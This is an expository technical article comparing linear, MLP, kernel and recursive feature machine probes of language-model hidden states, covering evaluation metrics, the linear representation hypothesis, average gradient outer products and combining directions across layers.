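# Kernel and recursive feature machine probes of model representations, compared with linear and MLP probes

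## Hidden states, linear probes and what a probe can show

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network, without changing the network, to find out whether those vectors carry certain information, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), traces the method's use in language processing to about 2015. Most probes are linear, meaning they score a vector by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates and adding a constant. But neural networks are nonlinear and may hold some information in a form that no weighted sum can recover. More flexible probes can recover such information. They include the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is itself a small neural network, and the kernel probe, one version of which is built on the recursive feature machine (RFM). How much the added flexibility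 helps depends a good deal on the training data, the test data and the choice of score.

### From prompts to a table of vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $k$ numbers. A stack of layers (also called blocks) then updates these vectors. Layer $\ell$ outputs a matrix $H^{(\ell)}$ with one row per token and $k$ columns. Each row is a hidden state, or activation. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, $k$ is 4,096 and there are 32 layers. Each layer can add information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, so the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt, and many studies keep only that row.

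For example, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, a paper on RFM probes, wanted to separate Isaac Newton from Cam Newton, the American football quarterback. They took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles, put the question "Is the following fact about Isaac Newton?" before each, and labelled the prompt 1 or 0 according to the article it came from. Running the model on $n$ such prompts and keeping the last token's hidden state at each layer gives one table per layer, with $n$ rows that each contain $k$ numbers and a label.

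Another method puts the concept in the prompt. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, start from 400 general statements and add to half of them an instruction, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage. The labels then record which prompts contain the instruction but, as they point out, the instruction may not bring on the concept for some prompts. A probe could also score well just by detecting the extra sentence.

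Training a probe means choosing its weights so that its scores match the labels on some of the rows. Researchers use other rows, the validation set, to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. They then score the finished probe on test rows not used in either step. Beaglehole and colleagues tried eleven penalty strengths for linear regression, using up to 256 validation rows.

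The source of the test rows matters as much as keeping them separate from the training rows. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes that detect malicious requests in the hidden states of Google's Gemma 3 models. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on one collection of malicious prompts scored 99.6% on unseen prompts from the same source, but 29.5% on HarmBench and 34.2% on AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. The probe evidently separated the original two classes using something in the hidden states other than general harmfulness.

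### Four linear baselines and the MLP probe

Write $h_i$ for the hidden state in row $i$ and $y_i$ for its label. A linear probe computes the score $s(h) = w^\top h + b$, where $w$ is a vector of $k$ weights and $b$ is a constant. Linear regression picks $w$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error plus a penalty:

$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

With 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred prompts, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly. The penalty, known as a ridge, selects one with a small norm.

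Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-s(h_i)})$, and minimises

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

Squared error penalises a score of 3 on an example labelled 1 because it overshoots the target, whereas the logistic loss is low because the score is a confident correct answer.

Difference in means needs no fitting. It subtracts the average hidden state of the $n_0$ negative rows from that of the $n_1$ positive rows:

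$$v = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{y_i=1} h_i - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{y_i=0} h_i .$$

The remaining baseline applies principal component analysis (PCA) to paired differences. Each positive hidden state $h_i^{+}$ gets a negative partner $h_i^{-}$, and the method forms $d_i = r_i\,(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-})$, where $r_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. It returns the unit vector along which these differences are largest:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \sum_i (v^\top d_i)^2 .$$

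The random signs are there because PCA normally subtracts the average first. If all the differences pointed the same way, that step would remove the direction the method is meant to find. The random signs also make the sign of $v$ arbitrary, so researchers flip it where necessary to make projections onto $v$ rise with the label. This method and difference in means each produce only a direction, so using either as a detector also requires projecting new hidden states onto that direction and choosing a cut-off.

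All four methods produce a list of $k$ numbers, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these lists are not interchangeable. Suppose the first coordinate of every hidden state were multiplied by ten and the next layer divided it by ten, so that the model computed the same function as before. The first entry of the difference in means would grow tenfold, while the first entry of a probe's weight vector would have to shrink tenfold to give the same scores. The difference in means is a displacement between hidden states, whereas the weight vector is a way of reading them, and relating the two takes an extra assumption about how to measure angles and lengths. A vector that works well for reading hidden states therefore need not work well when added to them.

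An MLP probe puts a nonlinear step in the middle:

$$s(h) = w_2^\top \phi(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \phi(z) = \max(0, z),$$

with $\phi$ acting on each entry separately. Take two coordinates that are each $+1$ or $-1$, and a label that is 1 when they differ. No linear probe gets all four cases right. An MLP with two hidden units does: $\max(0, h_1 - h_2) + \max(0, h_2 - h_1)$ equals 2 when the coordinates differ and 0 when they match. The freedom isn't cheap. On hidden states of 4,096 numbers a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, and an MLP with 100 hidden units has 409,801. Its training also starts from random weights, so two runs on the same table can give different probes.

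### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test rows that the probe classifies correctly. It is misleading when one class is rare. If a problem affects 2% of prompts, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate. Even when the classes are nearly balanced, a detector can miss every positive case and still score above 50%. When Beaglehole and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 to judge whether texts contained hallucinations (fabricated claims), the model's accuracy on one benchmark was 54.3%, but its F1 score was zero, which means it correctly flagged none of the texts with hallucinations.

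F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged rows that are truly positive, and recall is the share of truly positive rows that the probe flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

All of these require a decision threshold, a score above which the probe flags a row. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive row scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

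$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{y_i = 1} \sum_{y_j = 0} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s(h_i) > s(h_j)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s(h_i) = s(h_j)] \Big).$$

Suppose three positive rows score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and five negative rows score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Of the fifteen positive–negative pairs, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.5), so AUROC is 14/15, or 0.93. The other measures move with the threshold:

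| Threshold | Rows flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the threshold doesn't change it. A low F1 with a high AUROC can therefore mean that the probe ranked the rows well but its threshold is in the wrong place. It can also mean that positives are rare. If 1% of rows are positive, and a probe flags 90% of them along with 10% of the negatives, only about 8% of its flags are correct, and moving the threshold may not help much. In both cases the probe has picked up real information about the label, which a reader could not tell from the low F1 alone.

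### The linear representation hypothesis

The standard argument for linear probes rests on the claim that "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space", as a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues put it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits the claim's current popularity to that paper. The strong version of the claim covers every feature a network uses, and it looks false, since some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version covers only some features and is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as a feature it doesn't cover.

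Lee and colleagues propose a falsifiable version of the linear representation hypothesis. For a specified model, layer, feature and dataset, the feature is linearly represented if some linear probe (a linear function of the hidden state) predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance.

How a feature is defined can determine how well a linear probe performs. The survey describes work by Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on move records from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but those trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) still lists a model's encoding of a game board as evidence of highly nonlinear representation. The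 Othello result is a good reason to be wary of such evidence, since a nonlinear probe may only be compensating for an awkward choice of labels.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that training by gradient descent to predict the next token promotes linear representation of concepts. According to Lee and colleagues, this theory covers only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch.

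Linear probes also train quickly, need little tuning, and yield a direction that researchers can inspect or add to hidden states. Their main advantage in arguments about method is that their success is harder to credit to the probe itself. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, illustrate this concern with the extreme case of a system that captions pictures by training a language model on top of a frozen image encoder. The language model could be called a probe of the encoder, but nobody would conclude from fluent captions that the encoder can write. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) adds that larger probes need more training data.

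This protection is only relative. When there are fewer training prompts than coordinates, which is common, even a linear probe can nearly always fit any labels, including random ones. Testing on held-out rows reveals some of this overfitting, and control tasks, which retrain the probe on random labels, measure it directly. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) note in *Does My Representation Capture X?* that a linear probe can score highly only if the relation between hidden state and label is linear. A low score may therefore mean that the information is absent or that it is present in a nonlinear form. Davies and Khakzar argue for nonlinear probes on similar grounds, since a network has to make its classes linearly separable by the end but not in earlier layers.

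### Prediction, presence and use

Claims about probes often conflate three questions: whether a probe predicts the label better than a rival probe, whether the information is present in the hidden state, and whether the model uses it. Test scores are enough to answer the first, at least for the data tested. They are also evidence of presence if the probe succeeds and checks rule out memorising and shortcuts. A failure shows only that the information is not present in a form that this kind of probe can read. Test scores don't show whether the model uses the information, because the probe is separate from the model's own later layers, even though both take the same vector as input. Finding out what the model does with a hidden state requires changing that state and observing the effect on the output.

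Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network that makes the gap plain. It takes three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$ and outputs their sum. Its hidden layer has three units,

$$u_1 = i + j, \qquad u_2 = i + j + k, \qquad u_3 = k,$$

and its output is $0 \cdot u_1 + 1 \cdot u_2 + 0 \cdot u_3$. A probe on $u_1$ recovers $i+j$ perfectly. But feed in 1, 2 and 3, overwrite $u_1$ with 9 (its value for the digits 4, 5 and 6), and the output is still 6. A network that added $u_1$ to $u_3$ would have given 12.

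Suppose we add a label that is 1 when $i+j$ is from 6 to 12, and train probes to predict it from $u_1$ alone. A linear probe has only one threshold on $u_1$, so it classifies at most 79 of the 100 possible digit pairs correctly. An MLP with two hidden units can classify all 100 correctly by computing $3.5 - \max(0, u_1 - 9) - \max(0, 9 - u_1)$, which is positive exactly when the label is 1. The MLP predicts better, and the information is present in $u_1$, but the network never uses $u_1$. The network does depend on $i$ and $j$ through $u_2$, so when we claim that it uses information, we have to specify which part of the network we mean.

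Larger models show the same gap. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which a property such as verb tense never varied, so that it could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about as well from these models as from models whose task required it. Experiments that alter the hidden states of trained models have had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues, as Belinkov describes, shifted a language model's hidden states in the direction a probe indicated, which improved its subject–verb agreement on sentences designed to test it. Elazar and colleagues removed the information about a property that their linear probes could find in the hidden states, and found that easily decodable properties did not always matter much to the model's predictions.

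## How kernel probes and RFM probes work

A kernel probe scores a new hidden state by comparing it with every hidden state in the training set. The comparison uses a kernel, a function $K(h, h')$ that measures how similar two vectors are. A recursive feature machine (RFM) probe starts from the same kind of predictor but also learns which directions in hidden-state space should count towards similarity.

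### Kernel ridge regression

Given $n$ training hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the score of a new hidden state $h$ is

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K(h, h_i).$$

Each training example has one coefficient. A positive $\alpha_i$ raises the score of hidden states similar to $h_i$, and a negative one lowers it.

Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, a master's thesis on RFMs, derives this formula from linear regression. If the label depends on products of coordinates of $h$, a linear probe on $h$ can't fit it, but a linear probe on a longer vector $\phi(h)$ that lists all the products can. For two coordinates, $\phi(h) = (h_1^2,\ h_2^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,h_1 h_2)$. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, every step adds multiples of the training vectors $\phi(h_i)$, so the final weight vector has the form $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi(h_i)$. The score of a new hidden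 state is then $\sum_i \alpha_i\, \phi(h_i)^\top \phi(h)$, which depends on $\phi$ only through inner products.

We can compute those inner products without constructing $\phi(h)$. For this $\phi$, multiplying out shows that $\phi(h)^\top \phi(h') = (h^\top h')^2$. If $h$ has 4,096 coordinates, $\phi(h)$ has about 8.4 million entries, but the right-hand side only requires squaring one inner product of length 4,096. Some kernels correspond to an infinitely long $\phi(h)$, but we can still compute $K(h, h')$ with a short formula.

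To choose the coefficients, kernel ridge regression minimises squared error plus a penalty, just as ridge regression does for a linear probe. Write $\mathbf{K}$ for the $n \times n$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $K(h_i, h_j)$. The scores on the training rows are $\mathbf{K}\alpha$, and the squared length of the weight vector in the space of $\phi$ works out as $\alpha^\top \mathbf{K} \alpha$. So the quantity to minimise is

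$$\lVert y - \mathbf{K}\alpha \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \alpha^\top \mathbf{K} \alpha ,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives a closed form:

$$\alpha = (\mathbf{K} + \lambda I)^{-1} y .$$

Fitting the probe therefore means solving one linear system. Unlike MLP training, this gives the same probe every time for the same table and settings. With $K(h, h') = h^\top h'$, the formula reduces to a linear probe fitted by ridge regression without a constant term.

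### Bandwidth and ridge on four points

Most work on RFMs uses the Laplace kernel,

$$K(h, h') = \exp\!\big(-\lVert h - h' \rVert / L\big),$$

which equals 1 when the two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $L$ controls how quickly it falls.

Take again the two coordinates that are each $+1$ or $-1$, now with their product as the label, a problem that no linear probe can solve. For the kernel probe, each point has two neighbours with the opposite label at distance 2 and one point with the same label at distance $2\sqrt{2}$. By symmetry all four coefficients have the same size, and they come out as

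$$\alpha_i = \frac{y_i}{\kappa + \lambda}, \qquad \kappa = 1 - 2e^{-2/L} + e^{-2\sqrt{2}/L}.$$

With a ridge of $\lambda = 0.1$, the probe gives these scores to the training point $(1, 1)$ and to a new point a little further out:

| Bandwidth $L$ | Score at $(1, 1)$ | Score at $(1.5, 1.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

With the smallest bandwidth, the probe nearly reproduces the training label but gives a score close to zero for a point 0.7 away. With the largest, the similarities between the four training points are all at least 0.87, so their contributions mostly cancel and the same ridge penalty shrinks the scores much further towards zero. The middle bandwidth fits the training points and generalizes to the new one.

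If the ridge were zero, the probe would reproduce all four training labels exactly at every bandwidth. The Laplace kernel can fit any set of labels on any number of examples, as long as no two training hidden states are identical.

A Laplace kernel probe also behaves differently from a linear probe on inputs far from all the training examples. The input's similarity to every training example is close to zero, so the kernel probe's score is too. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, a score near zero favors neither class. If the labels are 1 and 0 and the probe has no constant term, a score near zero means "negative", so a detector would fail to flag the input. A linear probe's score instead keeps growing as a hidden state moves out along the weight vector.

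### From a fixed kernel to a recursive feature machine

The Laplace kernel weights all directions equally, which is a disadvantage in a space with thousands of them. Suppose the label depends on only one of 4,096 coordinates. Two examples with opposite labels that differ by 2 in that coordinate and by 1 in each of the others are 64.02 apart. Two examples with the same label that match in that coordinate and differ by 1 in each of the others are 63.99 apart. Because the distances are so close, the kernel gives both pairs nearly the same similarity.

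The remedy is to put a $k \times k$ matrix $M$ inside the distance:

$$K_M(h, h') = \exp\!\big(-\lVert h - h' \rVert_M / L\big), \qquad \lVert h - h' \rVert_M = \sqrt{(h - h')^\top M\, (h - h')} .$$

With $M = I$, this is the ordinary Laplace kernel. If $M$ gives the relevant coordinate a weight of 1 and every other coordinate 0.0001, the two distances become 2.10 and 0.64, so similarity now tracks the label. $M$ can also have off-diagonal entries, which let it weight any direction, not just single coordinates.

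An RFM gets $M$ from the predictor itself. The gradient $\nabla f(h)$ is a vector of $k$ numbers giving the rate at which the score changes as each coordinate of $h$ increases. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a $k \times k$ matrix, and averaging over the training examples gives the average gradient outer product:

$$\mathrm{AGOP}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\, \nabla f(h_i)^\top .$$

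As Pasternak explains, a diagonal entry of the AGOP is the average squared gradient for one coordinate, which measures how much that coordinate matters to the predictor. An off-diagonal entry shows whether two coordinates tend to move the score in the same direction. If the predictor ignores a coordinate, the gradient for that coordinate is always zero, so its row and column in the AGOP are zero, and using the AGOP as $M$ removes the coordinate from the distance.

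Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, turned this into an algorithm:

1. Set $M = I$.
2. Fit kernel ridge regression with the kernel $K_M$.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor on the training examples.
4. Set $M$ equal to the AGOP and go back to step 2.

For the Laplace kernel the gradient in step 3 has an explicit formula,

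$$\nabla f(h) = -\frac{1}{L} \sum_i \alpha_i\, K_M(h, h_i)\, \frac{M (h - h_i)}{\lVert h - h_i \rVert_M} ,$$

but it breaks down when $h$ is itself a training example, because one term then divides zero by zero. The kernel has a sharp peak there and no slope. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, a later version of the method for tables of data, simply leave that term out.

The formula also implies that an RFM cannot return a direction along which its training examples never vary. In the first round, every gradient is a weighted sum of differences between training hidden states, and later rounds stay within the span of those differences. With 400 training examples, the AGOP has at most 400 non-zero eigenvalues, however many coordinates the hidden states have.

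The idea came from a study of neural networks. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the matrix $W^\top W$ describes which input directions the layer amplifies. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks and found that this matrix closely resembled the AGOP taken with respect to the layer's input, with median correlations above 0.85. They then enabled kernel machines to learn which input directions to use by computing the AGOP directly, without a network. An MLP probe also learns these directions, but it does so by adjusting its weights in small steps, whereas an RFM probe alternates between solving a linear system and computing the AGOP.

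### Settings and cost

Training an RFM probe requires choosing a bandwidth $L$, a ridge penalty and a number of rounds. The bandwidth interacts with $M$, since multiplying $M$ by 100 has the same effect as dividing $L$ by 10. If the AGOP's overall size changed from round to round, a fixed $L$ would have a different effect each time. Beaglehole and colleagues avoid this in *xRFM* by dividing $M$ by its largest entry after every round.

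They also put the typical number of rounds at ten or fewer, and they keep the round that performs best on validation data, which may not be the last. Without reweighting, the result is an ordinary kernel probe. More rounds give more weight to the directions the predictor already relies on. This helps if the first fit was roughly right, but it can also reinforce a mistake.

An experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues shows how much an RFM can change between rounds. They took 553 photographs of aeroplanes and trucks, 500 of them aeroplanes, and added a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The RFM classified all its training images correctly from the first round, but its test accuracy was only 55.8%. Over later rounds, $M$ concentrated on the star's pixels and test accuracy rose to 100%. They had deliberately added a ridge to slow this down, and without it one round was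 enough. The gain on ordinary data is smaller. Across their 121 tabular datasets, average accuracy was 83.8% with a fixed Laplace kernel and 85.4% with an RFM.

The *xRFM* paper stretches the data by the AGOP raised to a power $c$, usually $\tfrac{1}{2}$ or $\tfrac{1}{4}$, which controls how strongly each round reweights directions. Setting $c = \tfrac{1}{2}$ reproduces the distance $\lVert h - h' \rVert_M$ above. If one direction has a hundred times the AGOP eigenvalue of another, $c = \tfrac{1}{2}$ stretches it ten times as much and $c = \tfrac{1}{4}$ only about three times as much. Another option is to keep only the diagonal of the AGOP. This suits tables in which each column has its own meaning, such as longitude or income, but a probe that did this could only reweight individual coordinates of the hidden state and would miss a concept spread across many of them.

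RFM probes need a good deal of tuning. The study that trained probes to separate the two Newtons tried six bandwidths and five ridge penalties for each RFM, with eight rounds for each combination. On a 32-layer model that comes to 7,680 kernel fits, compared with 352 fits for linear regression with eleven penalties. The extra settings make the RFM more likely to do well on the validation rows by chance, which matters when there are few of them.

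Fitting these probes takes little compute at the sizes common in probing. Solving the linear system takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, computing the gradients $n^2 k$, forming the AGOP $n k^2$, and taking the square root of $M$ by standard methods $k^3$. With 400 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the matrix root takes the most operations and the linear system the fewest. When the training set is large enough, the linear system takes the most and the matrix root the fewest. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put the practical limit for solving the system directly at about 100,000 examples and use an approximate solver above that. Beaglehole and colleagues report in *xRFM* that direct solvers need more than 40 gigabytes of graphics memory from about 70,000 examples.

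Running a trained kernel probe takes more computation and memory than running a linear one. A linear probe computes one inner product per hidden state. A kernel probe trained on 400 prompts has to keep all 400 hidden states, about 1.6 million numbers, and measure the distance to each of them. The matrix $M$ adds nearly 17 million entries per layer. This overhead would matter for a monitor that checks every token a model produces, unless it discards the kernel predictor and keeps only the directions.

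### A nonlinear score and linear directions

An RFM returns the fitted predictor $f$ and the matrix $M$. The predictor assigns each hidden state a score and can fit nonlinear patterns in the data. The top eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions to which $f$ is most sensitive on average. In *xRFM*, Beaglehole and colleagues describe this as a form of "supervised" PCA, since it finds the directions along which the prediction varies most.

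Much of the research on language models uses only the directions. Davarmanesh and colleagues, for instance, use the top eigenvector of the AGOP as the concept vector, where linear or logistic regression would use its normalised weights. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) does the same. It scales the vector to length 1 and, as with PCA, chooses the sign that makes the projections $h^\top v$ correlate positively with the labels.

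Reducing $f$ to one vector $v$ discards every other direction, along with the shape of the score along $v$. If the score rises, levels off and falls again, the vector shows only that the score changes along $v$. A paper may report that a "nonlinear probe" detects a concept when the detector was only a projection onto $v$, so the reader has to check whether the paper used $f$ or the vector.

Both products describe the predictor, which may rely on something other than the intended concept. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained an RFM to recognise lipstick in photographs of faces, and the AGOP put much of its weight on the eyes. When they replaced the eyes in every test photograph with those of one person, the RFM did 39% worse. Replacing the lips in the same way made it only 6% worse. Hidden states can't be inspected like photographs, so a direction that tracked an unintended feature would be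 harder to notice.

Averaging over the data also hides differences between subsets of it. The *xRFM* paper gives an example in which the label depends on $x_1, x_3, x_5$ when $x_0$ is positive and on $x_9, x_{11}, x_{13}$ when it isn't. A single RFM identifies all seven coordinates as relevant but doesn't show which ones matter in which half of the data. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore split the data at the median along the top AGOP direction, repeat the split on each part until the parts are small enough, and train a separate RFM on each. A concept that a language model encodes differently in code and prose would pose the same problem for a probe trained on a mixture of the two.

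### Three cases worked by hand

How an RFM's directions relate to a linear probe's weights depends on the shape of the function that the predictor has fitted. Three simple functions cover most cases. The calculation for each assumes that the predictor has learned the function exactly.

**A linear function.** Let $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. Its gradient is $w$ at every point, so

$$\mathrm{AGOP}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w w^\top = w w^\top .$$

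This matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, $\lVert w \rVert^2$, with eigenvector $w / \lVert w \rVert$, which is the linear probe's direction. Putting $M = w w^\top$ back into the kernel makes the distance between two hidden states $|w^\top (h - h')|$, the difference between their linear scores, so the next round uses no other information about them.

In practice, a Laplace kernel fitted to a few hundred examples is never exactly linear, and its top eigenvector is only close to $w$. How close depends on the amount of data and the noise, as does the accuracy of a linear regression on the same rows. If the concept is linear, the RFM and the regression estimate the same direction, and the RFM's estimate may be more or less accurate than the regression's.

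Radhakrishnan and colleagues sometimes subtract the average gradient before forming the outer products. This variant fails for a linear function. The gradient of a linear function is $w$ everywhere, so subtracting the average leaves zero. The AGOP is then also zero and cannot recover the direction of $w$.

Suppose the label is $f(x) = x_1^2$, where $x_1$ takes the values $-2, -1, 0, 1, 2$ equally often and the other coordinates are irrelevant. The labels are then $4, 1, 0, 1, 4$. The products of each value and its label sum to $-8 - 1 + 0 + 1 + 8 = 0$, so $x_1$ is uncorrelated with the label and linear regression gives it a weight of zero. A linear probe would therefore miss the dependence on $x_1$, even though $x_1$ completely determines the label.

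The gradient is $2x_1$ in the first coordinate and zero in all the others. Its square averages $(16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16)/5 = 8$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{AGOP}(f) = 8\, e_1 e_1^\top ,$$

where $e_1$ is the unit vector along the $x_1$ axis. The RFM finds the right axis. But $-e_1$ is just as good an eigenvector as $e_1$, and the usual rule for choosing between them relies on a correlation that is zero here. On a real sample, chance decides. Drop the example at $-2$ and the correlation is positive, so the vector points right. Drop the one at $2$ instead and it points left.

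Neither sign would be correct, because the label increases in both directions away from zero. Adding $e_1$ to all five points moves $1$ to $2$ and raises its label from 1 to 4, but moves $-2$ to $-1$ and lowers its label from 4 to 1. Steering with this vector would therefore strengthen the concept in some hidden states and weaken it in others.

**A product.** Let $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ on the four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, the same problem as in the bandwidth table. The gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, which is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$ when the coordinates match, and $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ when they differ. Averaging the outer products gives

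$$\mathrm{AGOP}(f) = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The two eigenvalues are equal, so every direction in the plane is a top eigenvector. With only these two coordinates, $M$ is still $I$ after the RFM's first round. If there were also irrelevant coordinates, the AGOP would separate the plane from them, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues found with noisy inputs of 30 coordinates. It would still weight all directions within the plane equally.

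Software asked for "the top eigenvector" will return one even when the top two eigenvalues are tied. If it returns the $x_1$ axis, the projection is $+1$ or $-1$ and is useless for predicting the label, since each value occurs equally often with both labels. If it returns the diagonal, the projection $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ is $\pm\sqrt{2}$ when the label is $+1$ and zero when it is $-1$. A nonlinear predictor could then determine the label perfectly, but a linear one still could not. It is safer to keep both eigenvectors whenever the top two eigenvalues are close.

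The tie also depends on units. Multiply $x_1$ by ten and divide $f$ by ten to compensate. The points are now $(\pm 10, \pm 1)$, the labels haven't changed, and the gradients are $(\pm 0.1, \pm 1)$. The AGOP becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the $x_2$ axis as its clear favourite. A gradient shrinks when the coordinate's scale grows, just as a linear probe's weights do, so an RFM direction too is a vector for reading hidden states and need not be a good one to add to them.

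### Combining directions from many layers

A model with 32 layers gives 32 tables of hidden states, and no single layer need be best for every prompt. Layer aggregation uses them all. It trains one probe per layer, takes the top $r$ directions from each, and collects them as the columns of a $k \times r$ matrix $V_\ell$. For a new prompt it projects each layer's hidden state onto that layer's directions and strings the results together:

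$$z = \big(V_1^\top h^{(1)},\ V_2^\top h^{(2)},\ \dots,\ V_m^\top h^{(m)}\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of layers. With two directions per layer and 32 layers, $z$ has 64 entries. A second predictor, the aggregator, then learns to predict the label from $z$. It should learn from rows that the layer probes haven't used, because an overfitted layer looks excellent on its own training rows and the aggregator would lean on it too heavily.

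Researchers can use any predictor as the aggregator. The study of the two Newtons tried linear regression, logistic regression and another RFM, and it kept one direction per layer whenever it paired RFM directions with a linear or logistic aggregator. Suppose the aggregator is linear regression, with weights $a_\ell$ for layer $\ell$ and a constant $c$. Then the detector's score is

$$s = c + \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} a_\ell^\top V_\ell^\top h^{(\ell)} = c + \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} u_\ell^\top h^{(\ell)}, \qquad u_\ell = V_\ell a_\ell .$$

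After training, each $u_\ell$ is a fixed list of $k$ numbers. The score is a weighted sum of hidden-state coordinates plus a constant, so the detector is a linear probe on all the layers at once. With two layers of two coordinates each, directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(1, 0)$, weights $2$ and $-1$, and a constant of $0.5$, the detector is

$$s = 1.2\,h^{(1)}_1 + 1.6\,h^{(1)}_2 - h^{(2)}_1 + 0.5 ,$$

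and no trace of a kernel remains in it. The nonlinear step chose the directions and then dropped out.

Using logistic regression as the aggregator changes little. It passes $s$ through an increasing function, so the ranking of the prompts, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same, and a cut-off on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on a linear score.

A detector of this type can still outperform an ordinary linear probe, because it uses every layer, while most linear probes use one, and has far fewer weights to estimate in its last step. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, linear regression on all 32 layers would have to fit 131,072 weights plus a constant. Once the directions are in place, the aggregator fits only 32 weights plus a constant, which helps when there are only a few hundred prompts. But some linear probe on the same hidden states must give identical scores, so better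 performance from this detector is evidence that the RFM chose good directions from limited data, not that the model encodes the concept nonlinearly.

A linear aggregator fails on both the square and the product. For the square, $f(x) = x_1^2$, the RFM finds the $x_1$ axis and passes on the projection $x_1$, but the best linear prediction of the label from $x_1$ is a constant. For the product, the aggregator fails even when it receives the projections onto both directions. An RFM aggregator could solve both problems because it can fit a nonlinear function of its inputs, which would be $x_1$ for the square and $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the product. Replacing the projections with each layer's nonlinear score $f_\ell(h^{(\ell)})$ would also work.

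Two comparisons can therefore separate the possible sources of an improvement. The first tests the choice of directions by replacing RFM directions with linear-regression directions while keeping the aggregator linear. The second keeps the directions fixed and replaces the linear aggregator with a nonlinear one, to test whether the projections contain structure that a weighted sum misses.

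## Theory and synthetic tasks: what an RFM has been shown to recover

The worked cases above assume that the predictor has learned the right function. In practice it learns from a limited number of examples, and its AGOP may emphasize the wrong directions, or may recover the right ones before the predictor becomes accurate. Synthetic tasks help check this because researchers choose the rule behind the labels and so know which directions an RFM should recover.

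### The neural feature ansatz

RFMs grew out of the resemblance between a trained layer's matrix $W^\top W$ and its AGOP. The neural feature ansatz is the claim that

$$W^\top W \propto \mathrm{AGOP}^{\,s}$$

for some power $s > 0$. In other words, the layer amplifies most the input directions that most affect the output. The original statement by Radhakrishnan and colleagues has $s = 1$, and later versions allow other powers.

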